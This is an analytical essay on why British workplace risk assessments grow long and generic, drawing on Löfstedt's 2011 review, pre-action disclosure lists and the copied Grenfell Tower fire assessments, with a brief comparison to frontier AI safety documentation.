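# Risk assessment as defensive paperwork, in workplaces and in frontier AI

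## The duty to assess workplace risk and the record it requires

In a workplace risk assessment, an employer examines what could hurt people in the course of its work, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and what it ought to do about it. Every employer in Great Britain has a legal duty to make one, and employers with five or more employees must also record the main results. Critics say that many of these records run long, have little to do with the job in hand, and exist so that the firm has something to show if anyone asks. A defensive assessment is one written mainly to protect its author or organisation from blame, claims or penalties. The law requires less writing than many employers suppose.

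### Hazard, risk and what is reasonably practicable

In a bakery with six staff, the stone steps down to the flour store might get wet when it rains and whenever someone mops. The steps are a hazard, something with the potential to cause harm. The risk combines the chance that they cause harm with how bad that harm would be. *Management of health and safety at work* (2000), the code of practice from the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), that accompanied the present rules, also includes the number of people exposed in the extent of a risk. The same steps therefore carry a larger risk if six bakers take sacks down them than if the owner goes down once a week to read the meter.

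People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, but an authority that regulates hazards regardless of risk will restrict things that seldom hurt anyone, and may push people towards something more dangerous. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), an independent review of British health and safety law for the government, gives the example of the speed restrictions that followed the Hatfield rail crash. They sent more commuters onto the roads, where the risk of death is greater.

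Section 2(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 obliges British employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", so they need not remove every risk. Under the test Lord Justice Asquith had set out for those words in 1949, an employer weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still required when its burden slightly outweighs the risk it would avert.

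Smith (2011), in *Health and safety*, a briefing for Members of Parliament, quotes a legal handbook on three further points: the employer must prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, the employer must make the comparison before any accident, and the employer's ability to pay is irrelevant.

The baker would struggle to justify leaving non-slip treads off the steps, because they cost little compared with the harm of a broken hip. Rebuilding the shop to remove the steps would add a little more safety at great expense. She could probably show that this expense was grossly disproportionate, though not by arguing that she couldn't afford it. A warning sign would be cheaper than either, but HSE advised employers to deal with a risk at its source, and gave the example that treating or replacing slippery steps is better than putting up a sign.

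### What the Regulations require

Regulation 3 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to employees at work and to other people whom the business affects, such as customers and delivery drivers. Under the regulation, the purpose of the assessment is to identify the measures the employer needs to take to comply with health and safety law. An employer who completes an assessment but makes none of the necessary changes has not fulfilled that purpose.

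The Regulations require an assessment to be "suitable and sufficient" but do not define the phrase. In its code, HSE said the detail should be in proportion to the risk. Employers could usually ignore insignificant risks and risks of ordinary life that the work did not make worse, and they did not have to anticipate unforeseeable ones. A small business with few or simple hazards needed only informed judgement and a look at the relevant guidance. A firm with a complicated process might need a specialist for part of the assessment, while nuclear plants and sites holding bulk hazardous substances needed the most developed methods, which could include quantified risk assessment. In every case, HSE wanted assessors to consult the employees concerned and to watch how people actually did the work, because practice may differ from the manual.

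Regulation 3 requires the employer to assess risk but sets no qualification for whoever does the assessing. Smith nonetheless tells MPs that a "competent person" must do it, which HSE explains as someone with enough training and experience or knowledge for the situation. Under HSE's current guidance, *Steps needed to manage risk*, employers can do the assessment themselves or appoint a competent person to help. The baker therefore doesn't need a consultant to assess her steps. She must review the assessment if she has reason to suspect it is no longer valid, such as a fall on the steps, or if something significant changes, such as the location of the flour store.

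Only employers with five or more employees must record the significant findings of their assessment and any group of employees especially at risk. With four staff, the baker would still have to assess the steps but would not have to record anything. With six, a record like this would be enough: "Steps to store, slippery when wet; staff and delivery drivers; treads and handrail fitted, mop after closing." HSE has given employers an example of about that length, a single line on welding fume and the ventilation that controls it, and advised that for most people the paperwork "does not need to be a big exercise".

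One item in the older code could be used to justify longer records, although the code did not ask for length and its rule of proportion discouraged it. HSE said the significant findings should include the precautions in place, any further action needed, and proof that a suitable and sufficient assessment had been made. It added that, in many cases, employers would need to record enough detail to demonstrate this to an inspector or a safety representative. Such a record is both an instruction to managers and evidence for the employer. One line is enough to instruct managers about the steps, but a nervous employer may feel that no length is enough to prove the assessment was adequate.

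### Where the duty came from

The law on workplace safety was once far more detailed. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens counted nine main groups of statutes, supported by nearly 500 subordinate instruments. Robens said the system's first defect was that there was "simply too much law". Much of that law dealt with the physical circumstances of work, and comparatively little with the workforce or how employers organised the job. The 1974 Act, based on his report, was intended to replace industry-by-industry prescription with general duties, on the principle that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. It also led to the creation of HSE.

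An employer can hardly judge what is reasonably practicable without some assessment of risk, so the Act already implied a duty to assess it. The European Framework Directive of 1989 made this duty explicit and extended it to all occupations. Britain implemented the Directive through regulations that came into force in 1993, and the 1999 Regulations replaced them.

Some practitioners blamed the paperwork on the duty itself. Smith reports that John Shattock, a consultant at the advisory firm Croner, told the *Daily Telegraph* in 2004 that the 1974 Act had set goals and left employers to meet them, whereas the European rules added later had led to a growth of formal risk assessment that was more prescriptive and bureaucratic.

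### What Löfstedt found

Similar complaints came from many sources in the following years. In 2005 a House of Commons committee examining school trips found that some schools and local authorities demanded excessively long risk assessments, with needless duplication. In March 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, professor of risk management at King's College London, to review all the regulation that HSE administered, about 200 sets of regulations and 53 codes of practice, and to look for rules it could simplify, merge or abolish.

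He issued a public call for evidence and received over 250 responses, from employers large and small, trade unions, victims' groups, insurers, lawyers and academics. He also held more than 30 meetings and joined inspectors on visits to building sites, a forestry business, a gas terminal and other places. A panel of five, drawn from Parliament, employers and unions, oversaw the work. But he reported finding relatively little robust, independent, peer-reviewed research on what the regulations achieve, so his diagnosis of risk assessment rests largely on what people with a stake in the regulations told him. Although a review of regulatory burdens gives unhappy people good reason to respond, the vast majority of employers and their organisations thought the regulations broadly fit for purpose.

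Löfstedt cited a government exercise which calculated that the average business spends about 20 hours and just over £350 a year on administration under the Management Regulations. Those figures cover the Regulations as a whole, although risk management and risk assessment were the most expensive administrative elements. The total is manageable for an average firm, but another report he cited found that small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large ones.

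He was more worried about how organisations spent those hours. Many were producing or buying lengthy assessments that might not be relevant to their real risks, and some were trying to cover every conceivable risk, "sometimes at the expense of controlling the significant risks in their workplace". The bakery, for example, might have a thick folder with pages on paper cuts and kettles but still have no treads on its steps. There was too much focus on the written record, and health and safety had come to look separate from the daily running of the business.

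Löfstedt supported the legal duty to assess risk, although he wrote that it had become a "bureaucratic nightmare" for some businesses. He called the requirement an important part of managing risk, and later in his report he wrote that, on the evidence he had seen and heard, there was "no question" in his mind that it was a fundamental step for any business. He found little evidence that the regulatory requirements themselves caused the unnecessary steps that some businesses took. He attributed those steps mostly to other causes, including fear of civil litigation, consultants and other third parties who encouraged unnecessary paperwork, and regulators who enforced the rules inconsistently.

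Official advice partly supports his view. HSE's leaflet for employers, *Five steps to risk assessment* (2006), included the advice "Don't overcomplicate the process", and since 2000 the code had advised them to keep detail in proportion. A firm that commissioned a huge document in 2011 was acting against the regulator's advice, either for reasons that came from elsewhere or because it had never read the advice. The second is quite possible, since some of those who wrote to Löfstedt found the codes too long and technical for many businesses. He accepted that the law's bulk and lack of clarity could add to the confusion, and that small firms unsure what "reasonably practicable" meant might do too much or too little. "Suitable and sufficient" surely has a similar effect. An employer who cannot tell how much is sufficient has a reason to do too much, and to that extent Shattock had a point.

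It does not follow that the duty should be abolished. Löfstedt wanted HSE to revise the code, and reported the view that it should make clearer that employers need to record only the significant findings. He also welcomed a European advisory group's proposal to exempt very small firms doing low-risk work from keeping a written record, though he wanted a thorough study of costs and benefits first. Both changes would reduce the paperwork but still require employers to assess risks. Figures he cites elsewhere in the report also offer an argument for compulsion. A small business can expect an accident only once in fourteen years, so it learns slowly from experience. In one survey, almost 70 per cent of businesses put legal obligations among their three main reasons for managing health and safety, while 24 per cent put experience of accidents among them.

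A year earlier, Lord Young of Graffham, a former cabinet minister, had proposed larger cuts to the duty in *Common Sense, Common Safety* (Young, 2010). He saw a compensation culture as the main problem, and objected that offices and classrooms came under the same rules as factories. He proposed to exempt employers from assessing the risks of staff who work from home in low-hazard conditions, and to exempt self-employed people in low-hazard work altogether. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents replied that low-hazard workplaces can also have serious dangers. It said that someone with a desk job who also drives 25,000 miles a year is as likely to be killed as a builder. Löfstedt would exempt the self-employed only where their work posed no potential risk of harm to others, and he opposed lighter rules for firms just because they were small, since small firms tend to have more accidents.

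The government accepted Löfstedt's recommendations in full. Since October 2015, self-employed people have had a duty to assess risk only if their business is of a kind that the law prescribes. All employers must still make a suitable and sufficient assessment, and those with five or more employees must record its significant findings.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now publish comparable documents. These include safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, testing and controlling severe risks; system cards, which report the tests, results and safeguards of a single model; and risk reports, in which a developer periodically makes its case for how much risk its models pose and why it accepts that risk. Löfstedt's distinction between the assessment and its record applies here too, because such a document, like the baker's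 record, can come from a real search for hazards or be written mainly to show that a document exists.

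## How fear of injury claims drives excessive records

Löfstedt examined the fear of lawsuits in more detail than the other outside pressures on employers. An employer who expects an injured worker to sue may write and keep far more records than the law requires, hoping they will help it defend itself.

### Prosecutions and claims

Health and safety regulation is criminal law. HSE and local authorities enforce it, and a court can punish an employer who breaks it even if nobody gets hurt. An injured worker seeks compensation by suing the employer in the civil courts. The employer's insurer usually pays, since nearly all employers in Great Britain must carry insurance against such claims.

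Löfstedt concluded that most employers worry much more about injury claims than about HSE. Workers made over 78,000 employer liability claims in 2009/10, about seventy for each of the 1,090 prosecutions HSE brought in 2008/09. Löfstedt called that number of prosecutions relatively low, and it was down from just under 2,000 in 2001/02. He also cited an HSE research report in which fear of litigation was a key cause of disproportionate safety management.

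But the same claims statistics show just under 220,000 claims in 2000/01, and the number fell by almost two thirds over the next nine years. MPs, consultants and Lord Young all complained about paperwork during that period. If claims produce paperwork, the amount is evidently not proportional to the number of claims.

A worker could not sue for a breach of the 1974 Act's general duties, but until 2013 could usually sue over an injury that resulted from a breach of regulations made under it. The Management Regulations, which contain the duty to assess risk, were an exception until 2003, when an amendment allowed employees to base a claim on an employer's failure to make a suitable and sufficient assessment. HSE paid for a survey of the amendment's effect on claims. The researchers found no significant increase, but they had little evidence and thought they had probably looked too early to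 see a trend.

### From the accident to the filing cabinet

Suppose one of the baker's staff slips on the wet steps to the flour store and breaks a hip. A solicitor writes to the bakery, enclosing a second copy of the letter for its insurer. Both sides should then follow a pre-action protocol, a code of conduct for disputes that have not yet reached court. These protocols came out of Lord Woolf's *Access to Justice* report and were meant to get the two sides to exchange information early and settle.

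Under the Ministry of Justice's published version, the bakery or its insurer must reply within 21 days and then has up to three months to investigate. If the insurer denies liability, it should enclose the documents relevant to the dispute, but if it admits liability in full, it need only produce those relevant to the amount of compensation. Smaller claims start with a form under the Ministry's *Pre-Action Protocol for Low Value Personal Injury (Employers’ Liability and Public Liability)*, and move to the main protocol if, for example, the defendant does not admit liability.

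An annex to the main protocol lists the documents likely to matter in each type of claim. The solicitor Opacic (2023) points out in *Does pre-action disclosure need a shake up?* that the list for workplace accidents is significantly longer than the rest. It has 28 general entries, compared with five for a fall on the public highway, plus a separate list for each set of regulations that might apply. Löfstedt counted 13 such sets of regulations in 2011.

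For an accident on the steps, the general entries would cover the accident book, all relevant risk assessments, every document about arrangements for cleaning up spills, and the worksheets of whoever does the mopping. The list for the Management Regulations would add the assessment from before the accident, the reassessment after it, and training documents. The baker's one-line record would satisfy only one or two of these requests. With four staff she would have needed no record, but a solicitor working from the annex could still ask for everything listed.

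The protocol describes the lists as "specimen, but non-exhaustive", and early disclosure is not meant to encourage "fishing expeditions". A court will ask whether the parties complied in substance and is unlikely to care about technical shortcomings. But Löfstedt heard that some claims handlers treat the lists as definitive, and that insurers will not contest a claim if any of the paperwork is missing, because they think they can't defend it. Health and safety consultants then advise their clients to keep very large numbers of records in case they end up in court. Löfstedt thought this could be one reason employers feel the need to complete a risk assessment for every activity.

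Insurers have to produce the documents on liability only if they fight a claim. If the claim is modest and the file has gaps, paying is probably cheaper than arguing about what happened on the steps. The baker may have fitted good treads, but her insurer pays anyway because nobody kept a mopping log, so she starts keeping one the next year.

However, the evidence is stronger for some links than for others. The list is public and can be checked directly. The Risk and Regulation Advisory Council, a government advisory body, had already reported that the protocols were leading consultants to recommend very large numbers of records to small organisations, and people who wrote to Löfstedt repeated the point. His only evidence for the claim that insurers give up on defensible cases was what people told him, and he gave no figure for how often it happens. He said only that it "could be" a reason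 for the excess of assessments.

In *Standard disclosure in workplace claims* (2023), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for injured workers, complains that defendants often hand over a risk assessment made after the accident but not the one from before it, although both are on the standard disclosure list. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers assess everything in advance for fear of a claim. Some of these employers presumably never made an earlier assessment, and others may have had one they preferred not to show. The complaint comes from one side's lawyers, who give no numbers either, but it suggests that many firms have too few useful records.

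A thick folder can also hurt the firm that keeps it, because the civil courts' disclosure rules require a party to produce documents that damage its case as well as those that support it. If the baker's consultant noted the wet steps on page 40 two years ago and the baker still fitted no treads, the folder is good evidence for her injured employee. An assessment of every conceivable risk protects a firm in court only if the firm also acted on the risk that caused the injury.

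### The belief in a compensation culture

British newspapers and politicians have long complained of a "compensation culture", in which people sue over any mishap. Several reviews looked for one before 2011, but Löfstedt wrote that "no evidence has been presented for its existence". A House of Lords committee thought the idea rested more on widely reported anecdotes than on extensive analysis.

Many of the people he heard from disagreed. One trade body's members said that the appetite for compensation had grown considerably, and a company reported three times as many claims in 2010 as in 2004, while injuries in its industry were in long-term decline. The company described this as an average rise of 50 per cent a year, but tripling over six years is about 20 per cent a year. The company's increase may still have been real, but the national count of claims was far lower at the end of the decade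 than at the start.

The Better Regulation Task Force, another advisory body, offered the most plausible way to reconcile the two. It called the compensation culture a myth but found that belief in it, encouraged by media coverage, significantly affects how employers behave. Few employers look up the national total of claims. They read about a school that banned conkers, or see an advertisement for no-win, no-fee lawyers, which Lord Young thought had added significantly to the belief. So fear of claims could keep producing records while claims fell.

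If so, changing the law might do little until employers hear about the change and believe it. The government did try to change beliefs directly. In April 2012 HSE set up a Myth Busters Challenge Panel to take complaints about advice given by insurers, consultants and employers. The panel had considered 100 cases by Christmas, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *A progress report on implementation of health and safety reforms* (2012). HSE also reported that "health and safety gone mad" press stories fell by 12.5 per cent between 2010/11 and 2011/12, and gave the panel some of the credit, though the panel started only as that period ended.

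### Stark v Post Office

Löfstedt was also concerned about strict liability, under which an employer must pay for an injury even if it was not at fault. His example was a postman, Mr Stark, who was riding a bicycle supplied by the Post Office when part of the front brake snapped and he went over the handlebars. No inspection could have found the defect.

Under the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1992, every employer "shall ensure that work equipment is maintained in an efficient state". The first court took this to mean reasonable maintenance. It found that the Post Office had done everything it could to check for faults, and Mr Stark lost. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that "shall ensure" creates an absolute duty. The broken brake was therefore enough to prove the breach, and Mr Stark received compensation.

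The Scottish solicitor Wowk (2012), in *Mending the safety net*, called strict liability "ubiquitous" in health and safety regulations. The rule has some merit, since Mr Stark was hurt doing his job on his employer's bicycle and the Post Office could bear the cost more easily than he could. Löfstedt accepted that strict duties may sometimes be necessary, or that a European directive may require them. But he objected to awarding compensation for a technical breach that the employer had no opportunity to foresee or prevent, because he thought this could stop employers from taking a common-sense approach.

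Stark is a poor illustration of why employers keep too many records, though, because the Post Office would have lost even with a perfect maintenance log. Where liability is strict, records don't help the defence, and an employer who understood the law would not bother with them. They are useful where the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Stark may well have added to the general alarm among employers, who, as Löfstedt found, tend not to distinguish safety regulation from civil law. But the pressure to document comes more from the list of documents and from ordinary disputes about reasonable care.

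### What happened to the reforms

Löfstedt asked the government to clarify and restate the original purpose of the disclosure list. When he reviewed progress in January 2013, a revised draft of the protocol no longer contained the list, and a working group hoped to bring the new version into force that April. Löfstedt hoped removing the list would curtail the claims handlers he had heard were using it inappropriately.

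A redraft kept the list. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, commenting on the redraft, objected that the list was full of references to repealed legislation, but considered it important and wanted it updated. In November 2021, HSE raised the matter again with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts. A first consultation opened in December 2022 (New Law Journal, 2022), and a second followed in June 2023.

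In the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Standard Disclosure in Workplace Claims Consultation* (2023), a sub-committee agreed with HSE that there was "considerable repetition", with risk assessments, training records and inspection records appearing under one set of regulations after another. It proposed replacing the lists with a single table, though it admitted that a table might encourage a tick-box approach or lead people to overlook relevant documents. It also asked for views on proportionality, which the existing text did not mention.

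The claimants' lawyers defended the list's detail. They described a worker who suffered catastrophic injuries in a faulty lift. The employer disclosed documents piecemeal, but the list gave the worker's solicitor grounds to insist on the maintenance records, and then on a signed statement that the employer had searched and found nothing more. An engineer could therefore examine the lift knowing that all the available documents were to hand. This is a fair point about the purpose of records, since a maintenance log written without a lawsuit in mind may be the best evidence of why a lift fell. The lawyers also opposed a sentence in the draft reminding readers that employers need record only the significant findings of a risk assessment, arguing that advice to businesses has no place in a protocol. Yet many employers are likely to learn from the list what paperwork others expect of them, and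 the sentence would have corrected the misunderstanding that Löfstedt complained about.

In April 2026 the published protocol still carried the old lists. One of them covers the Construction (Head Protection) Regulations 1989, which Löfstedt had recommended revoking in 2011 because they duplicated later rules. Old regulations are still useful in claims for diseases that take decades to appear, but that hardly explains a section on hard hats. The law firm Weightmans' *Workplace Claims Pre-action Protocol Disclosure Consultation* includes the complaint that claimants often ask defendants for extensive documents, "sometimes untailored to the particular claim". So the reform aimed most directly at paperwork never took effect, and its failure is not evidence of whether it would have worked.

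The reform of civil liability took effect and went further than Löfstedt had proposed. He wanted the government to look at the strict duties one by one, and either add "reasonably practicable" or stop workers from suing over a breach. Section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed the right to sue for breach of almost all health and safety regulations, including those that already said "reasonably practicable". Since October 2013 an injured worker has, with few exceptions, had to prove negligence. On the facts the courts accepted, Mr Stark would have had little chance of proving it against the Post Office. While the measure was still before Parliament, Löfstedt wrote that it was "more far-reaching than I anticipated" and asked the government to watch for unforeseen consequences. He still hoped that the two changes together would reduce unnecessary paperwork.

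There is reason to doubt that section 69 weakened the incentive to keep records. The claims it abolished were those in which records were least useful. Records are most useful in negligence claims, which remain, because the worker must show that the employer failed to take reasonable care and the risk assessment is an obvious place to look. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), about a home carer who slipped on an icy path, the Supreme Court accepted that a reasonably prudent employer will assess the risks of its work. Claimants' lawyers also cite the judgment for approving a description of the risk assessment as a "blueprint for action". The accident happened before 2013, but the court's reasoning about negligence applies to later ones too. An employer with good legal advice therefore has about as much reason to keep an assessment as before, and perhaps more.

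Section 69 ended workers' right to sue for breach of most regulations in 2013. Claim numbers after that year can't isolate its effect, because the government also changed how injury claims were funded. It reformed no-win, no-fee agreements and banned lawyers from paying for referrals in injury cases, and either change could have reduced claims on its own. A proper test would compare how much employers wrote before and after section 69. The available evidence is more indirect. Ten years after the right to sue ended, workers' solicitors were still asking for documents regulation by regulation, and HSE was still trying to get the list shortened.

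### New Zealand without the lawsuits

Since 1974, a state scheme in New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries, at work and elsewhere, regardless of fault. In return, the law bars almost all suits for compensation over the injuries the scheme covers. If fear of being sued were the main source of safety paperwork, New Zealand employers should have much less of it.

In *From sensible to stupid*, an article for a New Zealand safety magazine, Hamilton-Hart, a professor at the University of Auckland's business school, says many readers will recognise "burdensome and apparently pointless compliance activities". She blames two things. One is the aim of minimising risk, written into New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Since nobody can remove all risk, businesses always have more to do, and they try to protect themselves by following whatever outsiders call best practice. The other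 is what HSE has called "blue tape", the obligations that businesses and private bodies impose on each other. Standards organisations, certifiers and safety professionals favour written policies and matrices because these are easy to audit. She does not mention lawsuits as a cause.

This shows that a country can have the problem without injury suits. Suits may still add to it in Britain, because Hamilton-Hart doesn't measure how much New Zealand firms write, and her one remark about a trend, that the compliance burden keeps rising, is about the United Kingdom. New Zealand employers can also still be prosecuted, which gives them a different reason to keep records. But the comparison weakens the case that reforming civil liability would be enough.

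### The case that the burden is a myth

Others rejected Löfstedt's premise that employers face too much regulation or paperwork. Phil James, Steve Tombs and David Whyte all gave evidence to his review, Tombs and Whyte through the Institute of Employment Rights, a think tank close to the trade unions. In *An independent review of British health and safety regulation?*, James, Tombs and Whyte (2013) place the review within three decades of government policy in which ministers have held that they must minimise the protection of workers for the sake of business. They argue that the Coalition government assumed from the start that regulation was unduly burdensome and bad for the economy, and said so most enthusiastically about health and safety. They question the review's independence in their title and mock Lord Young in the subtitle, "From common sense to non-sense".

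In *Health and Safety Gone Mad?*, a briefing that predates the review, Tombs and Whyte called the belief that red tape was strangling business "entirely ill-informed". They argued that the evidence on enforcement showed "quite the opposite", and they thought it a dangerous time for workplace safety. James and colleagues also dispute the review's risk-based remedy, in which inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous workplaces and largely leave the others alone.

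Fidderman, in *Review of Löfstedt report on health and safety regulation*, was more favourable, calling the review "driven by evidence, and balanced", unlike Lord Young's. Löfstedt rejected radical change and defended the duty to assess risk, so the critics are partly objecting to the government that commissioned him and to what it might do with his findings.

Much of the data in his own report supports the critics on the burden of regulation, above all the falls in prosecutions and claims. But the data do not show that the excess paperwork is imaginary. The disclosure list is as long and repetitive as employers say, and HSE, which has no interest in weakening safety law, spent years trying to get it shortened. There can also be too little enforcement and too much paperwork at the same time, because a firm that seldom sees an inspector may still have an insurer and a consultant asking for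 its records.

The critics were right to expect fewer inspections. Löfstedt reported in 2013 that local authorities were on course to make 16,400 unannounced proactive inspections that year, 86 per cent fewer than in 2009/10. He was content with this trend and saw the new enforcement code as a step towards a more proportionate approach. Yet he had written in 2011 that inspection is an effective way to secure compliance and can significantly improve safety if targeted at key groups. Whether a cut of that size did harm depends on how dangerous the workplaces were that inspectors stopped visiting, which can't be determined from the number of inspections.

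## How templates and bought-in assessments become generic

An employer whose insurer or customer wants to see a risk assessment will seldom write one from scratch. It can download a template, hire a consultant, or copy the one from its last site. Most of the borrowed text will be true, because one bakery or warehouse has much the same dangers as the next. But unless somebody compares the text with the actual building, the assessment will be generic, fitting many sites equally well.

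### How an assessment loses its site

Suppose the baker with the wet steps hires a consultant who has already assessed a bakery in the next town. He opens that file, changes the name and address, and spends half an hour in her shop. He leaves in the entry on a large spiral mixer, which she doesn't own, in case she buys one. He adds entries on kettles, paper cuts and glare from computer screens, because he may get the blame if a kettle scalds someone and his file doesn't mention kettles, while an unnecessary page does him no harm. The baker signs the finished assessment. Its entry on slips and trips, on page 14, is only "keep floors clean and dry", with nothing about her steps, because the other bakery was all on one floor.

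*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) describes how safety documents grow on Australian building sites. It draws on interviews with 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. Many talked about safe work method statements, which builders there must write for high-risk work. A union representative complained of 32-page statements and found it hard to remember anything past the first few pages. An employers' representative said some had reached 60 to 90 pages. A consultant explained that people add to the document after every incident and nobody takes anything out, so "by trying to cover everything, we cover nothing". Because nobody read the statements, firms gave workers a second, shorter assessment to fill in on a card before each task.

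Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, and construction companies, which would save money if they had less paperwork, helped fund the study. But the union officials and regulators, who have no such interest, made many of the same complaints.

### An invented example: two warehouses

Suppose two firms have identical warehouses, one in Leeds and one in Hull. In both, forklifts reverse round a blind corner that staff cross on foot to reach the packing bench. Both firms score each hazard on a 5 by 5 grid, multiplying likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5. Under their own rules, both must act on any score of 15 or more.

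| | Leeds | Hull |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 40 | 3 |
| Entry on forklifts | "Moving vehicles" | "Forklifts reverse round blind corner by bay 4, across the route to packing" |
| Likelihood × severity | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Further action | "Staff to take care" | "Move walkway; fit mirror until then" |

The Leeds manager bought a template with the scores already filled in. A likelihood of 2 is probably fair for a typical warehouse with straight aisles, but nobody in Leeds asked whether theirs was typical. The Hull manager spent a morning on the floor with the drivers, and one of them told her about two near misses at the corner.

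Multiplying the ratings also loses information. In the Leeds file, grazed knuckles from handling wire cages have a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 2, because they happen all the time and do little harm. Their score of 10 is the same as the score for a forklift crushing someone, so a manager who reads only the totals in a list of 40 hazards has no reason to look harder at the forklifts.

Both files would pass a check that the manager signed and dated the assessment, scored every hazard, named the people at risk, listed the precautions and set a review date. A checker impressed by length would prefer the Leeds file, although only the Hull file would lead anyone to move a walkway.

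The grid is not to blame for all of this, since the Hull manager used it too. She did better because she watched the work first. In *Risk Assessment*, an article for the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, Leathley (2025) writes that a good assessment "is not about tables and matrices" and advises assessors to begin by analysing the task. Assessors can easily miss hazards if they have not defined the task clearly.

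British officials knew about these faults long before Löfstedt's review. In 2003 the regulator, HSE, published *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a research report by Gadd and colleagues. They searched the literature for criticisms of risk assessment methods and compared examples of good practice with pitfalls HSE had met, with 26 case studies. The pitfalls that JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency services, passed on from the report include using a generic assessment where the job needs a specific one, using consultants ineffectively, and leaving out employees with practical knowledge of the work. Others are failing to link hazards to precautions, doing nothing with the results, and carrying out the assessment to justify a decision already made.

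Leeds made at least three of these mistakes. But Gadd and colleagues also listed failing to identify all the hazards of an activity and considering the risk from only one activity. A short assessment can have these faults too, so the Hull manager's three entries are good only if she looked for other hazards. The catalogue shows what goes wrong but not how often. It fits Löfstedt's view that the duty to assess is sound and the problem is how people carry it out.

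### The fire risk assessments for Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Fire safety law required a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the building's fire risk, the same words that apply to workplace risks generally. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) has a chapter on how the assessments came about. A tenant management organisation (TMO) ran the tower for the local council.

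In September 2009 the consultancy Salvus assessed the building. Salvus's assessor, Carl Stokes, was a former firefighter who had never assessed a high-rise block of flats. Salvus's managing director reviewed his work at least twice. Stokes listed 51 defects and classed 19 of them as breaches of the law.

Janice Wray, who ran health and safety at the TMO, was not unhappy with the work but found Salvus "very rule-bound" and reluctant to challenge the London Fire Brigade. The TMO then asked for tenders to assess its medium-risk buildings. It chose Stokes, who had set up on his own, scored highest for quality and charged the least. Nearly all the qualifications he listed in his tender were non-existent, irrelevant or meaningless. The only one he stated correctly came from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators. The Inquiry concluded that his willingness to argue the TMO's side against the fire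 brigade was a material factor in his appointment.

He went on to assess all 650 of the TMO's properties, and nobody reviewed his work. He earned nearly £250,000 for the assessments, according to Barker's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 36* in the trade magazine Inside Housing.

Stokes used a standard template that the TMO, the council and the fire brigade had approved. He copied text into his Grenfell assessments from earlier ones and from his assessments of other buildings. In October 2014 he reported on the condition of pigeon netting on the balconies of Grenfell Tower, which had no balconies. The netting still appeared in both of his 2016 assessments, because he knew that nothing had changed on pest control and had not reread the section. Nobody at the TMO noticed the error. The Inquiry called the copying "lazy and careless" and thought that Wray, who told it she was "spread very thinly",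 could not have read the documents with any care.

Pigeon netting hardly matters to fire safety, but the mistake shows that neither the author nor the customer was checking the text against the tower. More important details were wrong in the same way. At a meeting in September 2010, Stokes collected information about the TMO's fire safety arrangements, none of it specific to any building. He used it in assessments of several buildings and did not update it in the next seven years. He recorded that he had consulted the tower's estate assistant in 2010, 2012 and 2014, but the assistant did not remember this. At Adair Tower, another TMO block, Stokes wrote that the flats' front doors had self-closing devices. In October 2015, about two weeks before a fire there, the fire brigade issued a notice identifying a door without one.

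The risk assessment for Grenfell Tower left out a serious hazard in the smoke extraction system. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 37* reported that by October 2014 Stokes had received an email describing the system as "beyond repair". He wrote only that it was "being upgraded" as part of the refurbishment. When counsel asked where he had recorded that the system was not fully working, he accepted that he hadn't. Contractors replaced it in 2016, before the fire, but for more than a year anyone relying on the assessment could have assumed that the old system would work.

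Every one of his Grenfell assessments also began with a "Legal statement", which advised the TMO that it did not have to give a copy to anybody, including the fire authority, and that the document could be used against the TMO later. An expert witness told the Inquiry that this was unnecessary, confrontational and wrong in law, and the Inquiry agreed. The statement is clear evidence of a defensive assessment, because its author expected the document to find faults in the building and worried about who might see them.

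In the last quarter of 2015 Rebecca Burton, a fire brigade team leader, began telling the TMO that Stokes's work was not good enough. She said his assessments for Adair and Hazlewood Towers were not suitable and sufficient, and that he tended to choose the most convenient parts of different guides. In June 2016 two of the TMO's senior staff nonetheless wrote in an annual report that the TMO had suitable and sufficient fire risk assessments.

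A better assessment might not have prevented the disaster. The fire spread over the outside of the building through its cladding. The TMO never expressly told Stokes to consider the external walls, and the official guidance suggested doing so only if there was reason to think they affected the barriers between flats. A careful assessor with the same brief might have missed the danger too. The Grenfell documents are better evidence of how an assessment can stop matching its building than of how many lives a good one would have saved.

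One comparison suggests that supervision makes a difference. Stokes listed 51 defects in 2009, when Salvus checked his work, and 23 hazards in December 2010, when he worked alone. Repairs may explain some of the fall, and the two forms were different, so the numbers prove little by themselves. But the Inquiry treated the lack of any quality control as a structural weakness, and a check by a second reader seems more likely than a shorter form to have raised questions about the balconies.

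The Inquiry later recommended regulating fire risk assessors and making their accreditation mandatory, as the trade magazine FMJ reported. This should keep out people with invented qualifications, but it would do less to prevent copying, since a well-qualified assessor with hundreds of buildings has the same temptation to copy.

### The case for templates

A template is often the only help a small firm can afford. Assessment already costs small firms far more per employee than large ones, and commissioning a separate consultant's study for every corner shop would widen the gap. The law doesn't require each assessment to be original. In its *Five steps* leaflet, HSE told employers that they could work out the necessary precautions themselves, but that the easiest way was to compare what they were doing with good practice. HSE's 2000 code also allowed employers to use "model" assessments for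 similar workplaces if they adapted them to each one.

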